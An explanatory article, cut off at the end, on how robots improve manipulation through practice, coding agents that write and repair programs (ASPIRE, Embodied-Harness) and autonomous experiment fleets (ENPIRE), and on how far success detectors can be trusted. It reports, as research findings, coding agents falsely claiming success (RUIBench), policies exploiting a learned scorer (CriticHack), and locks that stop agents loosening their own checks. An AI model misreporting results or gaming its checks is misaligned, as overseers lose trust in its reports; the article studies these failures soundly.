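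Humanoid gives before-and-after figures for three tasks. These are also company figures, from training runs on its own robots before customer use.

| Task | Robot time | Output per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | 5 days | 291 to 412 rings | 60% to 67% of grasps |
| Handing bottles to a person | 3 days | Up 85% | 80% to 98% |
| Lifting storage totes with both arms | 4 days | 122 to 279 totes | 77.6% to 98.9% |

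The company combined faster playback with practice. For the rings, it first ran the policy at 1.25 times its original speed. In one run at that speed, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 because the arm pulled away before the gripper had closed. Practice brought the reward back to its old level, and the company then raised the speed to 1.5 times the original and repeated the process. When it ran the original policy at 1.5 times straight away, performance was too poor for practice to fix. The robot practised only the picking, the hardest part of the job, but the whole job got faster.

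Practice improved both speed and reliability in the tote task. The average attempt fell from 22.9 seconds to 12.8, which alone would multiply output by about 1.8. Fewer failures multiplied it by another 1.3, and together these account for the whole increase in output.

Humanoid also checked whether practice had caused its gains. During each run, the old policy handled about a tenth of the attempts. In one run the reward rose from 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy's reward rose just as much, which showed that the conditions had become easier and the robot had learned nothing. The company says it measures all its gains against the old policy running at the same time, which makes them more credible than gains measured against earlier results.

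The target for the packing arm is 99.9% success. At 98.9%, the arm would fail on 22 boxes a day, compared with two at 99.9%. Humanoid expects that more robot time will close the gap, because progress on real robots has so far followed the same curve as simulations that reach 100%. This extrapolation is hopeful, because the last failures on a real line may come from worn grippers or damaged parts that the simulator doesn't include.

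### When a faster cycle produces less

Often a robot does have to trade speed against reliability, and the right balance depends on what a failure costs. If an attempt takes t seconds, succeeds with probability q, and loses a further L seconds when it fails, then

good boxes per hour = 3,600 × q ÷ (t + (1 − q) × L)

Suppose the packing arm takes 30 seconds per box and succeeds 98% of the time, and a faster policy takes 20 seconds but succeeds 90% of the time.

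| Time lost per failure | 20 seconds at 90% | 30 seconds at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 125 good boxes an hour | 113 good boxes an hour |
| 120 seconds | 101 | 109 |
| 300 seconds | 65 | 98 |

The two policies pack boxes at the same rate when each failure wastes about 92 seconds. When failures waste less time than that, the faster policy packs more boxes but needs far more attention. With 60 seconds lost per failure, it fails about 14 times an hour, compared with about twice for the slower policy. If a worker has to walk over each time, or if some failures break a part, the slower policy may be cheaper even when it packs fewer boxes.

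By the same formula, SAIL's fastest result isn't necessarily better than simple fast playback. SAIL wiped the board in 10.4 seconds with 70% success, while fast playback took 14.5 seconds with 90%. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, SAIL needs less time per success only when each failure adds less than about four seconds beyond the attempt itself. Ten attempts per method are too few to be sure of either success rate.

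A reward also sets a trade-off between speed and reliability, even if nobody has calculated it. In RECAP each time step subtracts 1 from the reward, so a failure penalty of 1,000 makes one failure as bad as 1,000 extra steps. Physical Intelligence simply chose a large number for the penalty. A factory could base it on the time and parts it loses to failures.

### Practice refines the method it starts from

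All of these techniques start with a method that already works some of the time, and most keep the robot close to it. Physical Intelligence describes RECAP's search for new behaviour as "largely greedy" because it relies on random variation in the policy and on people stepping in. Humanoid likewise found that adding random noise to its robot's movements only led the robot to try similar movements. After practising with bottles, the robot picked up snack cans 40% faster but soft bags only 13% faster, partly because bags need a grasp it had never practised.

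The steps-to-go reward also tends to favor the methods people demonstrated. The model learned from demonstrations how long people take to finish from each situation, so it gives high scores to situations from which people finished quickly. A route that no demonstrator used may get a low score even if it is quicker.

To test how large an error their method could correct, Chen and colleagues sorted 37 failed attempts by how far the gripper had strayed from a successful path. The method produced usable corrections for all 14 near misses, which were typically within 3 cm. It did so for only 10 of the 15 larger errors, because it often couldn't find a similar success to work from. It also produced corrections for three of the eight attempts that could no longer be recovered.

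Practice can still produce a new technique within the old method. Ghasemipour and colleagues gave their block-pushing robots a toy banana, which none of the demonstrations included. At first the banana tended to spin in place when pushed. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips so that it moved without turning.

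Practice would make the packing arm quicker and surer at lining up each part in the air. It would be much less likely to lead the arm to discover sliding parts down the wall of the box. Suppose sliding takes six unusual movements in a row, and random variation produces each one time in ten. The full sequence would occur once in a million placements. At six parts a box, the arm makes 12,000 placements a day, so the first slide would take about 12 weeks to appear. Meanwhile, most half-finished slides would jam a part against the wall, so training would make those movements even rarer.

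## How can a robot rewrite its own program and find a different method?

A coding agent can write a program in minutes with all six movements for sliding the part down the wall of the box, rather than waiting for chance to produce them. When it runs the program on the next box, the part will probably jam the first time. But the agent can then read the program, work out which step caused the jam, and rewrite that step without giving up on sliding.

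### Programs written by language models

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed that a language model could write a robot's program from an instruction in ordinary language. They gave the model a few example instructions, each with matching Python code, and then a new instruction. For "move the coke can a bit to the right", the program moves the gripper to the can, closes it, reads its position, shifts it 10 cm and opens it.

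The language model writes such a program by combining primitives, which are ready-made functions that people supply, such as "find this object" or "move the gripper to this point". In simulated tests with unfamiliar instructions, the programs succeeded 80% of the time at multi-step tasks and 62% at tasks that needed spatial reasoning. A policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations almost never succeeded at either. On familiar spatial tasks, however, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the programs.

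These programs didn't improve with use. The model wrote each one once, and Liang and colleagues had no way to tell in advance whether it would work.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested how much success depends on the primitives, the functions a program can call. Twelve language models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, sometimes with functions that carried out whole steps and sometimes with only basic ones. Success fell as the functions became more basic. But basic functions allow more methods. A function that stacks objects in order is convenient, but it doesn't help with a job that requires stacking them some other way.

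With only basic functions, no model's first try matched the programs of human experts, who had debugged theirs until they worked 88.5% of the time. The models did better when they could read a program's output and correct it. Adding a written description of changes in the scene also improved the results, but adding raw camera images made them worse. CaP-Agent0, a system that combines these descriptions with several other aids, matched or beat the experts' programs on four of the seven tasks.

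### What an agent can change in a program

A program is a list of named steps. An agent can reorder them, replace a grasp with a push, or add a check without changing the rest.

A vision-language-action model has no such list. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, call its internal workings "largely a black box". They altered the instructions given to two of these models and traced which layers of the network reacted. Reversing a direction, such as left for right, had a strong effect, while naming an object that wasn't there had comparatively little. Such results help locate where an instruction matters, but an engineer can't use them to identify which of several billion numbers to change so that the arm slides a part instead of lowering it.

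Researchers can make some adjustments inside a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found groups of artificial neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, activating a "fast" group made the gripper move 28% further on average than activating a "slow" one. This is useful for tuning an existing method, but it doesn't add new steps.

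An agent that can read a program may still be unable to predict what the robot will do. As *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) points out, code is made of discrete symbols, while physical movement is continuous and depends on contact, calibration and chance. A line that lowers a part by 40 mm is clear, but the part may still catch on the cardboard. Some primitives, such as those that recognise objects, are themselves neural networks, so the agent can see what they returned but not why they returned it.

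### Finding the step that failed

If the packing arm fails to pick up a part, the camera model may have misjudged its position, the grasp may have slipped, or the motion planner may have found no path. The bare result doesn't distinguish between these. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a system from NVIDIA and four American universities that records enough detail to tell them apart. One coding agent works on each task:

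1. The agent writes a Python program from the available primitives.
2. Software runs the program and records every call to a primitive, including its inputs, outputs and any error, with images from just before and after where they help.
3. The agent searches the records for the call that caused the failure and repairs the program.
4. It runs the repaired program in several versions of the scene, and returns to the records if the program still fails.

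In one simulated household task, a wheeled robot had to drive up to a table and pick up a radio. The records showed that the camera model had located the radio, but each attempt to drive there had ended in a planning error. The program had chosen a destination within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the margin that the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions.

The agent left the camera and grasping code unchanged and added a routine that tries other directions of approach until one leads to a spot outside the margin. The robot then locates the radio again from there and picks it up. Without the records, an agent might have tried to improve the grasp, which the robot had never got close enough to attempt.

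### Keeping the repair

ASPIRE's skill library stores a general lesson from the radio program rather than the program itself. The lesson is to try approaching the object from other directions if the planner keeps failing because the destinations are too close to an obstacle. Each entry in the library describes the signs of a failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a short piece of code. Agents working on later tasks receive relevant entries as written guidance.

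Before an entry joins the library, a second agent has to reproduce its success. This agent starts fresh with the proposed entry and attempts the original task in some of the scenes. A coordinating agent admits the entry only if it worked again and uses only permitted functions. This check helps catch repairs that worked by luck or depended on something the first agent did but didn't write down. Each entry is checked only once, so it can still become outdated later.

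To see whether the library helps with new tasks, Lu and colleagues filled it with repairs from up to 90 simulated tasks. An agent then wrote one program for each of 20 longer tasks, without debugging it. Average success was 5% with an empty library, 14% with repairs from 25 tasks, 22% with repairs from 50 and 31% with repairs from 90. CaP-Agent0 scored 4%.

A larger library didn't help on every task. On one task that involved putting groceries in a basket, the success rate went from 78% with an empty library to 68%, then 2%, then 70% as the library grew.

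The library can also help with tasks that the system attempted too early. In another experiment, agents returned to five low-scoring tasks once the library was complete. Their success rate at putting a bottle in a drawer and closing it rose from 0% to 72%, though their rate for putting a mug in a microwave stayed at 0%. The agents also did more debugging the second time, so the library may not account for all of the improvement.

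### Searching over whole programs

An agent that only repairs one program may keep patching a method that can't work. To address this, ASPIRE uses evolutionary search, which tries a group of programs, keeps the results, and builds the next group from the best programs. It scores each program by its success rate in a small set of debug scenes.

1. Run the current program in the debug scenes and record its score and failures.
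2. Have the agent write several new programs, using the three best so far, the record of failures and the skill library.
3. Run each new program in the same scenes and add the results to the history.
4. If the best new program beats the previous best, it takes over as the best.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the best program reaches a target score or the rounds run out.
6. Extract reusable repairs from the history, and test the winning program once in held-out scenes, which the search never used.

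Here a language model changes the program based on what went wrong, whereas traditional evolutionary search makes random changes. A new program can therefore differ from the old one in many steps at once and still make sense.

Suppose the packing arm's current program succeeds with 9 of 15 test boxes, and the agent writes four alternatives and tests each on 15 boxes. Lowering the parts more slowly scores 10, gripping them at the other end scores 8, and tilting the box scores 5. Sliding the parts down the wall scores 12 and becomes the new best. In the next round the agent might combine sliding with a slower descent. Each round uses 60 boxes and takes half an hour.

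Scores from so few trials are rough, and progress is uneven. In one simulated task, moving a bowl onto a plate, the best program from each successive round succeeded in 62%, 60%, 60%, 18% and 86% of held-out scenes. In another, pushing a plate to a stove, success rose from 0% to 80% in one round.

The final choice can also go wrong. Lu and colleagues used 15 more scenes to choose between the program from ordinary debugging and the one from evolutionary search. On one task, they chose a program that succeeded in 8% of held-out scenes over one that succeeded in 84%.

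### Results in simulation

Most of the tests used LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks designed so that memorised movements fail. A task may swap the positions of objects or change which object the instruction names. For each task, ASPIRE debugged its program on 15 seeds, numbers that set the starting layout of a scene. It then ran one finished program on 50 other seeds.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the first drafts succeeded 14% of the time on average over 60 tasks. Debugging raised this to 62%, and evolutionary search to 72%. The gain from debugging reflects the detailed records, the repeated repairs and the skill library together, so it doesn't show how much the records contributed on their own.

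CaP-Agent0 scored 18% on the same tasks, and the vision-language-action model π0.5 scored 13%. The comparison with CaP-Agent0 is a little unfair, because ASPIRE had practised on 15 versions of each task. CaP-Agent0 wrote a new program for every scene and used older language models.

Newer models score close to the maximum on these tests. With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averages 99% success across all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks. It also reaches 100% on seven tasks from Robosuite, a simulator for one- and two-armed robots, including a nut-assembly task on which Opus 4.6 reached 9%. Ordinary debugging now solves most tasks, so evolutionary search adds little to the averages. It can still help with individual tasks, and it raised Claude Opus 5's success rate on one version of the microwave task from 0 to 42%.

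Luck can affect whether an agent finds a working method for a task. Lu and colleagues ran the same debugging process three times with Opus 4.6 on ten tasks, starting each time with an empty library. The average success rates were similar, between 59% and 67%, but the program for opening a middle drawer succeeded 100% of the time in one run and 0% in the other two. A factory might therefore get more from several independent searches than from one long one.

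With Opus 5.5, debugging took about 176 simulated attempts per task. The packing arm would need 88 minutes to pack that many boxes. If the search had an even chance of saving 4 seconds a box, the expected saving would make up for those 88 minutes after 2,640 boxes, or about a day and a third of packing. This doesn't count resets, damaged parts or the cost of the language model.

### Replacing the method

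A robot's success rate may rise just because it carries out the old method better. To check whether the methods themselves changed, Lu and colleagues compared programs written by four models with human demonstrations of the same tasks. In one task, the robot had to put an upright book under a shelf. In another, it had to push a plate to the front of a stove with a bowl and a box in the way. The percentages are success rates in 50 held-out scenes, without evolutionary search, and each description is based on one attempt.

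| Who controlled the robot | Book under the shelf | Plate to the stove |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Holds the book by its top edge, tilts it and slides it in | Pushes the plate straight there, in a layout with nothing in the way |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Carries the book above the cabinet and stalls (0%) | Pushes without moving the plate (0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rolls the book flat but puts it in the compartment above (2%) | Loses its grip and drags the bowl (0%) |
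| Claude Opus 5.5 | Knocks the book flat and pushes it under (68%) | Pushes the bowl and box aside, then pushes the plate (84%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rolls the book flat, drops it and pushes it under (22%) | Lifts the plate over the clutter and sets it down (62%) |

The gripper doesn't fit under the shelf while holding the book upright, so a firmer grasp or a smoother path wouldn't have helped. The successful programs changed the method by letting go of the book. No model found the human technique of tilting the book. The evidence for a new method is equally clear in the plate task, since Opus 5.5 and Astra solved it in different ways.

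Evolutionary search then greatly increased the success rates, to 100% for Opus 5.5 and 96% for Astra with the book, and to 94% and 92%, respectively, with the plate.

The weaker models mostly kept to grasping and moving, or to the obvious push, even where it couldn't work. In the microwave task, Opus 5 gripped the mug by its rim, and held that way the mug would go in only if the arm tipped it over. Once it was lying down, its handle got in the way of the door, and only 16% of attempts succeeded. Improving the last push would have helped little, because the problem came from the first grasp. Opus 5.5 and Astra held the mug by its handle and slid it in upright, succeeding in 96% and 98% of attempts respectively.

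A skill library may make up for some of the difference between models. Opus 5 scored 0% with the plate in the case study, but 88% in a separate run where it carried its skill library from task to task. Individual runs vary a lot, so some of that gain could be luck.

Astra's solution also departed from the wording of the task, because it lifted the plate instead of pushing it. The simulator accepted this, but a person with a reason for saying "push" might not.

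### From the simulator to real robots

Lu and colleagues next tested whether skills from simulation could help a real two-armed robot whose arms and control functions differed from those in the simulation. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 wrote and debugged programs for three tasks, with and without the matching skill to guide it. The table shows how many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, were used before the first success.

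| Task | Success without skill | Success with skill | Tokens without skill | Tokens with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million, with no success | 81.7 million |

The skills saved work on every task, and the agent might not have solved the drawer task without them. The 20 trials measured how reliably a finished program worked, not how reliably the agent would write another as good. The three simulated runs with the middle drawer are a reason for caution about the latter.

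ASPIRE can also learn directly on a real robot. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra tried to solve a Rubik's Cube with the robot's two arms. People gave it general guidance, and it could call a standard solver for the sequence of turns. It had to read the colours from camera images and learn how to hold the cube, turn one layer without moving the others, and recover when the cube slipped. It saved what it learned as text.

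| Attempt | Result | Total time | Completed turns | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsolved | 50 min 54 s | 3 | 16 min 58 s |
| 2 | Solved | 39 min | 5 | 7 min 48 s |
| 3 | Solved | 77 min 10 s | 25 | 3 min 5 s |

The estimated cost of the language model fell from $16.85 to $2.89 per turn, which still comes to about $72 for the third attempt.

The fall in time per turn overstates how much the robot learned. Each attempt's total time includes work that doesn't depend on the number of turns, such as inspecting the cube, and the third attempt spread that work over five times as many turns as the second. If the fixed work took about 29.5 minutes and each turn took about 1 minute 55 seconds, both solved attempts would have taken exactly as long as they did even if the robot had learned nothing between them. The better evidence of learning is that the robot failed the first time and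 then solved the cube twice.

NVIDIA has also published videos of robots using ASPIRE to unscrew a bottle cap and stack cups, but without success rates.

### Written guidance in place of new code

A robot can also change its method without writing a program. *Embodied-Harness* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model, called the Actor and the Reflector. The Actor controls the robot, and the Reflector reviews each attempt and revises the Actor's written guidance without changing either model's weights.

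The Actor looks at the scene and chooses one of five commands: move the gripper, rotate it, point it in a preset direction, open or close it, or return to the starting position. Conventional software calculates the joint movements. The Actor then looks at the result and chooses again, up to 45 times per attempt. It keeps a short summary of its progress and a detailed record of every command and result.

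After the attempt, the Reflector compares the Actor's plan with what happened. It also reads notes on earlier attempts at this task and lessons from other tasks. It assigns the problem to one of five categories, such as poor contact or a misidentified target, and writes guidance on what to do differently and when. For the packing arm, the guidance might be to press a part lightly against the wall before lowering it.

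Fan and colleagues tested the system with GPT-6 Astra on three sets of simulated tasks. They report two parts of RoboSPA separately, and the last column averages the whole set.

| Tasks | Before reflection | After four rounds | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0: varied scenes | 59.2% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| RoboSPA: spatial reasoning | 78.2% | 94.0% | 76.7% |
| RoboSPA: long tasks | 43.0% | 59.5% | 76.7% |
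| RMBench: tasks that need memory | 71.7% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The gains were largest in the early rounds. On RoboTwin 2.0, an earlier system using the same model and no demonstrations reached 53.2%, so most of the improvement over that system came from the rounds of reflection.

On the long tasks, removing the Actor's record of the current attempt reduced success from 59.5% to 32.1%, while removing the Reflector reduced it to 43.0%. When the Reflector didn't have to base its diagnosis on evidence from the attempt, success was 52.3%.

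On a real arm, the system succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, or 96.7%. It arranged letters correctly in nine of ten attempts, and placed and stacked blocks without failing. π0.5 averaged 40% on the same three tasks. These are small tests of fairly simple handling, and they don't show how much of the success came from reflection.

ASPIRE's tests used separate scenes for improvement and testing, but the other system's evaluation protocol doesn't mention doing so, so some of its guidance may be specific to the test scenes. The two systems also used different benchmarks, so their success rates don't show which approach is better.

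Programs have a practical advantage for repetitive work because once ASPIRE has finished a tabletop program, the robot can run it without calling the language model that wrote it. Embodied-Harness needs a new decision for every command. If the packing arm needed 24 commands per box and each decision took five seconds, the decisions alone would take two minutes per box. But the Actor can respond to events no one anticipated, while a program can handle them only if its code includes a suitable check.

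### What limits the search

The primitives limit what either system can invent. ASPIRE's agents can combine existing functions in new ways, but people must add new kinds of sensing or control. Suppose the packing arm has functions for moving to a position and closing the gripper, but none for pressing with a steady force. An agent could approximate a slide by commanding positions close to the wall. But if the boxes bulge by a few millimetres, the part will sometimes lose contact and sometimes jam, and rewriting the program may not fix the problem.

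Results also depend heavily on the language model. Lu and colleagues gave twelve models the same ten LIBERO-Pro tasks, with an empty library and no evolutionary search. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | $18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | $12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | $35 |
| Kimi K3, the best open-weight model | 78% | $58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 68% | $4 |
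| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | $24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% | $1 |

The best models aren't the most expensive to use, partly because they need fewer attempts. But a factory that has to run an open-weight model on its own computers would lose a good deal of performance. The gap is wider for Embodied-Harness on long tasks, where the best open-weight model reached 29.0%, compared with 59.5% for Astra. Giving Astra more time to reason didn't consistently improve its results.

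Finally, the search takes many attempts, and each one needs a fresh scene and a reliable way to judge the result. A simulator provides both automatically. In the Rubik's Cube experiment, a person scrambled the cube and reset the scene between attempts. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* addresses this by giving coding agents a repeatable cycle of resetting, running, checking and refining on real robots.

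## What must be in place before a robot can experiment on its own?

If the packing arm tried 200 times overnight to slide parts down the wall of the box, a person would have to judge whether the parts had gone in properly and empty the box after each attempt.

ENPIRE, which NVIDIA published in June 2026 with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, uses software for most of this work. It put coding agents in charge of up to eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, three or four cameras, a computer and its own agent. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in its slot, and cutting the tail off a zip tie. People help the agents prepare each task, and the agents then experiment on their own.

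### Stage one: limits, a detector and a reset

Safety limits restrict the arms' positions and movements but leave enough range for the task. If an arm exceeds a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the scene resets. The gripper also has a force cap, so if a pin misses its hole, the arm stalls instead of damaging the pin or the fixture, which is important when nobody is there to stop the arm.

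To get a success detector, people record a few minutes of successes and failures, label them, and specify how accurate and fast the detector must be. An agent then writes the detector as a program and revises it until it meets the specification. The agent is allowed to study the detector's mistakes on the labelled test examples, but not to train on them or change how the test is scored. But repeated revision against the same few minutes of examples probably makes the detector look more accurate than it will be on new attempts.

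For a zip tie, the detector has to establish whether the strap passes through the head. From a single angle, a strap lying across the head can look like one threaded through it, so the detector uses one camera above and another on the right. For each view, the software:

1. finds the head and the strap and draws a box around each;
2. traces their exact outlines;
3. checks whether the strap passes through the head by more than a set length.

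It then combines the two verdicts, so a failed attempt is less likely to pass because of one misleading view. The agent got the whole check to run in under 150 milliseconds.

A pin is harder to judge by eye because the hole hides the inserted end. The detector the agent designed for this task checks whether the tip lines up with the hole in the image, how far down the gripper has gone according to the arm's joint angles, and how much force is acting on the gripper. A pin resting on the rim may look aligned and push back firmly, but the gripper will be too high. A pin that has slipped down beside the hole may be low enough, but it will be out of line in the image.

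The agents also write the reset routine. For the graphics card, the software locates the card and its slot, grips the card, checks the motor torque to confirm the grip, pulls the card out and carries it to a starting position. A reset can fail like any other task, so the routine includes its own checks and retries. It also places the robot just before the hardest step, for example with a pin already above the hole. This saves robot time, but the robot then mostly practices inserting the pin rather than picking it up.

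A reset also determines which situations the robot practises. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents learned both a task and its reset on a real two-armed robot. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row or 12 hours. Six runs reached ten in a row, but when an operator set up ten new scenes for each resulting program, only one program succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four each.

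The agents rarely gave themselves difficult starts. In one agent's practice at Push-T, 10 of 64 starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 starts. A packing arm that always returned parts to the middle of the bin would get little practice at picking them out of the corners.

Once the detector and reset are ready, ENPIRE's agents can use them but can't edit them. This prevents an agent from raising its score by loosening the check, though the agent may still find a weakness in the check. The agents train on the detector's verdicts throughout the second stage, so the detector is not an independent evaluator, which Zhou and colleagues define as tests and scoring rules that the improvement procedure can't read, train on or change.

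### Stage two: the agents run the experiments

For pin insertion, the agents' goal was 50 consecutive successes. An agent reads research papers, proposes an idea, edits the training code, tries the result on the robot and examines the records. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an ordinary policy cannot edit its own training code.

The agents' software is much less restricted than the arms. An agent can run commands within its workspace without asking for approval, and it has unrestricted internet access.

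The agents share their work through Git, a system that programmers use to track and combine versions of code. Each agent works on its own version, reads what the others have tried, and copies changes that seem to help. In one run on the pin task, they tried 86 ideas in roughly three hours. NVIDIA plots the ideas as a tree and marks the main steps in the team's average success rate:

| Step | Gain in percentage points |
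|---|---|
| Mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning on the robot | 3.8 |
| Penalise the policy for departing from demonstrated movements | 10.8 |
| "Re-evaluate" | 12.5 |
| Adjust the strength of that penalty | 0.4 |
| Halve the number of examples in each training batch | 0.9 |
| Compensate for errors in the arm's controller | 1.3 |

The penalty was the most valuable new idea, but the largest gain, judging by its label, came from measuring again rather than from changing the policy. The curve averages each agent's best score so far. That score can only rise, so repeated measurement can raise the average even if no policy improves. If measuring again can add 12.5 points, a gain of 0.4 or 0.9 is too small to credit to a particular idea.

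NVIDIA compared three agents on Push-T: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running Kimi K2.6. All three solved it in simulation by writing and adjusting control programs. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Friction and contact vary from one real attempt to the next, so it is harder for an agent to tell whether a change helped. For later tasks, NVIDIA encouraged the agents to combine programs with trained policies. Newer, stronger models might do better on the original test.

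Good records can partly make up for not being able to look at images directly. On an easier version of Push-T on the real robot, Codex took 55 minutes to succeed when it could look at the images. It took 72 minutes when it had to rely instead on text records and code that extracted information from the images, and 99 minutes when it asked a separate model to describe them.

### More robots finish sooner but do more work

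The agents took about five hours to solve Push-T with one robot and two hours with eight. For pins, the time fell from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes. But the eight robots used a total of 16 robot-hours on Push-T, over three times as many as the single robot.

Each robot in a larger fleet also spent less of its time running experiments, because its agent spent more time reading about the others' work. The language models' token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. As the fleet grew, the total number of tokens needed to get a successful policy rose much faster than the time needed fell. The packing arm could complete a five-hour search in its idle hours in a single night, so a factory would need the larger fleet only if it had to have the policy sooner.

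### What the 99% success rate means

NVIDIA's headline result is a 99% success rate on its real-world tasks. The project page labels this "pass@8", which means the robot has up to eight tries to complete the task. If every try had the same chance q of success, independently of the others, the chance of succeeding at least once in eight would be

1 − (1 − q)^8

A robot that succeeded on only 44% of its tries would therefore have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, because the chance of failing all eight is 0.56^8, or about 1%.

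This is only an illustration, because NVIDIA stresses that its tries are not independent. The robot sees how one try failed before it makes the next, so later tries may go better, but they may also go worse, for instance if the first one jams the pin. The success rate on the first try could therefore be well above or below 44%.

Retrying after a failure is useful because the robot may still complete the task, such as inserting a pin on the third try, but retries take time. With a 44% chance of success per try, the packing arm would need an average of 2.25 tries per box. If each try took the full 30 seconds, a day's 2,000 boxes would take 37.5 hours. Retrying the same box also won't help if an earlier try cracked a part.

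### How far can a success detector be trusted?

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, review about 150 ways of checking a robot's work and divide them by who or what makes the judgement:

| Source of the judgement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Closest to what the task is for | Slow and expensive |
| A written rule | Cheap and repeatable | Only as good as the rule and its measurements |
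| A trained or general-purpose model | Works on many tasks from images | May fail on unfamiliar cases |
| The robot's own signals, such as its uncertainty | Almost free | Describe the robot's model, not the result |

In general, the less time and effort a check takes, the weaker the evidence from a good score. ENPIRE's zip-tie detector combines two of these sources, using neural networks to find the strap and the head and a written rule to determine whether one passes through the other. Wan and colleagues don't give an overall error rate, and they note that researchers report a check's error rate far less often than the success rate measured with it.

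*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models could judge whether a recorded attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures they recognise. Guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or about one wrong verdict in four.

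The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60. They also tended to mark doubtful attempts as successful. In one recording, the gripper never closed on some grapes, but the model marked the attempt as successful. The grapes looked held from one camera, while two others showed them still on the table. Extra cameras help only if the check uses one view to catch errors in another, as the zip-tie detector does.

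More reasoning didn't seem to help, since one model's reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones. Cropping the images to the relevant part raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points. None of the models used force or sound, although four of the sources had recorded one or the other. ENPIRE's pin detector has an advantage here.

The five models built specifically to detect robot failures did no better than the general models they came from, and most did clearly worse. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, scored 0.51 on FailBench, though its published accuracy was about 81%. The model labels almost every attempt a failure, and 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures.

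Newer models may be more accurate. In the FIND experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra judged all 100 pairs of images correctly. But those tasks involved moving cubes and opening drawers, where the result is easy to see, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the model would judge tasks with pins or tightly packed parts.

Written rules also give wrong verdicts, even in a simulator that tracks every object's position. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, examined the checks for 142 simulated tasks and found 61 defects in 49 of them. Forty of the defects let failed attempts pass. One check, for instance, gave a robot credit for shaking a bottle it had only lifted 3 cm. The other 21 defects rejected good attempts. When the researchers repaired the checks and scored the same attempts again, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed.

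Developers often test such checks on expert demonstrations, which cover only one way of doing the task. This is a particular problem for a robot looking for a new method. Suppose the packing arm's detector registers success only if the gripper finishes directly above the part, as it does when the arm lowers parts into the box. The detector would reject a part that the arm had slid perfectly into place, and training would steer the arm away from the better method.

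An agent's claim that it has succeeded is also weak evidence. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the results from a separate scorer. The agents, which included Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, often declared a task complete when it had visibly failed. Checking individual actions, such as whether the gripper had closed, was no substitute for checking the whole task.

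A detector that an agent builds without help can also be badly wrong. In a simulated test in SEAR, one agent based its detector on 16 attempts. Only three were failures, and in all three the object happened to stay still. The detector later judged 699 attempts successful and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent saved its conclusion as a fact, and later sessions relied on it. That run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The few minutes of examples that people give ENPIRE therefore need to include failures that look like successes.

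### How a false pass becomes a learned fault

When a robot trains on a detector's labels, the detector's mistakes become more serious, because a failed attempt labeled as a success can teach the robot to fail the same way again.

Suppose the packing arm starts practising sliding parts and succeeds in 10 of its first 100 attempts. If its detector is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures, it passes about eight of the successes and 21 of the 90 failures, so almost three-quarters of the attempts it rewards are failures.

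A better detector helps, but it can still pass many failures even if its overall accuracy is high. A classifier in *GroundedDream* (2026), trained for specific simulated tasks, judged 468 of 500 attempts correctly, or 93.6%. It missed only eight of the 276 successes but passed 24 of the 224 failures, or 11%. With those error rates, the packing arm's detector would pass about ten successes and ten failures. A new method that rarely works needs a stricter detector than an established method because it produces more failures to misjudge.

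False passes scattered at random mostly slow learning, since successes still earn a reward more often than failures do. The greater danger is a particular kind of failure that regularly passes. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a model called Robometer scoring its attempts from images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

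The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm:

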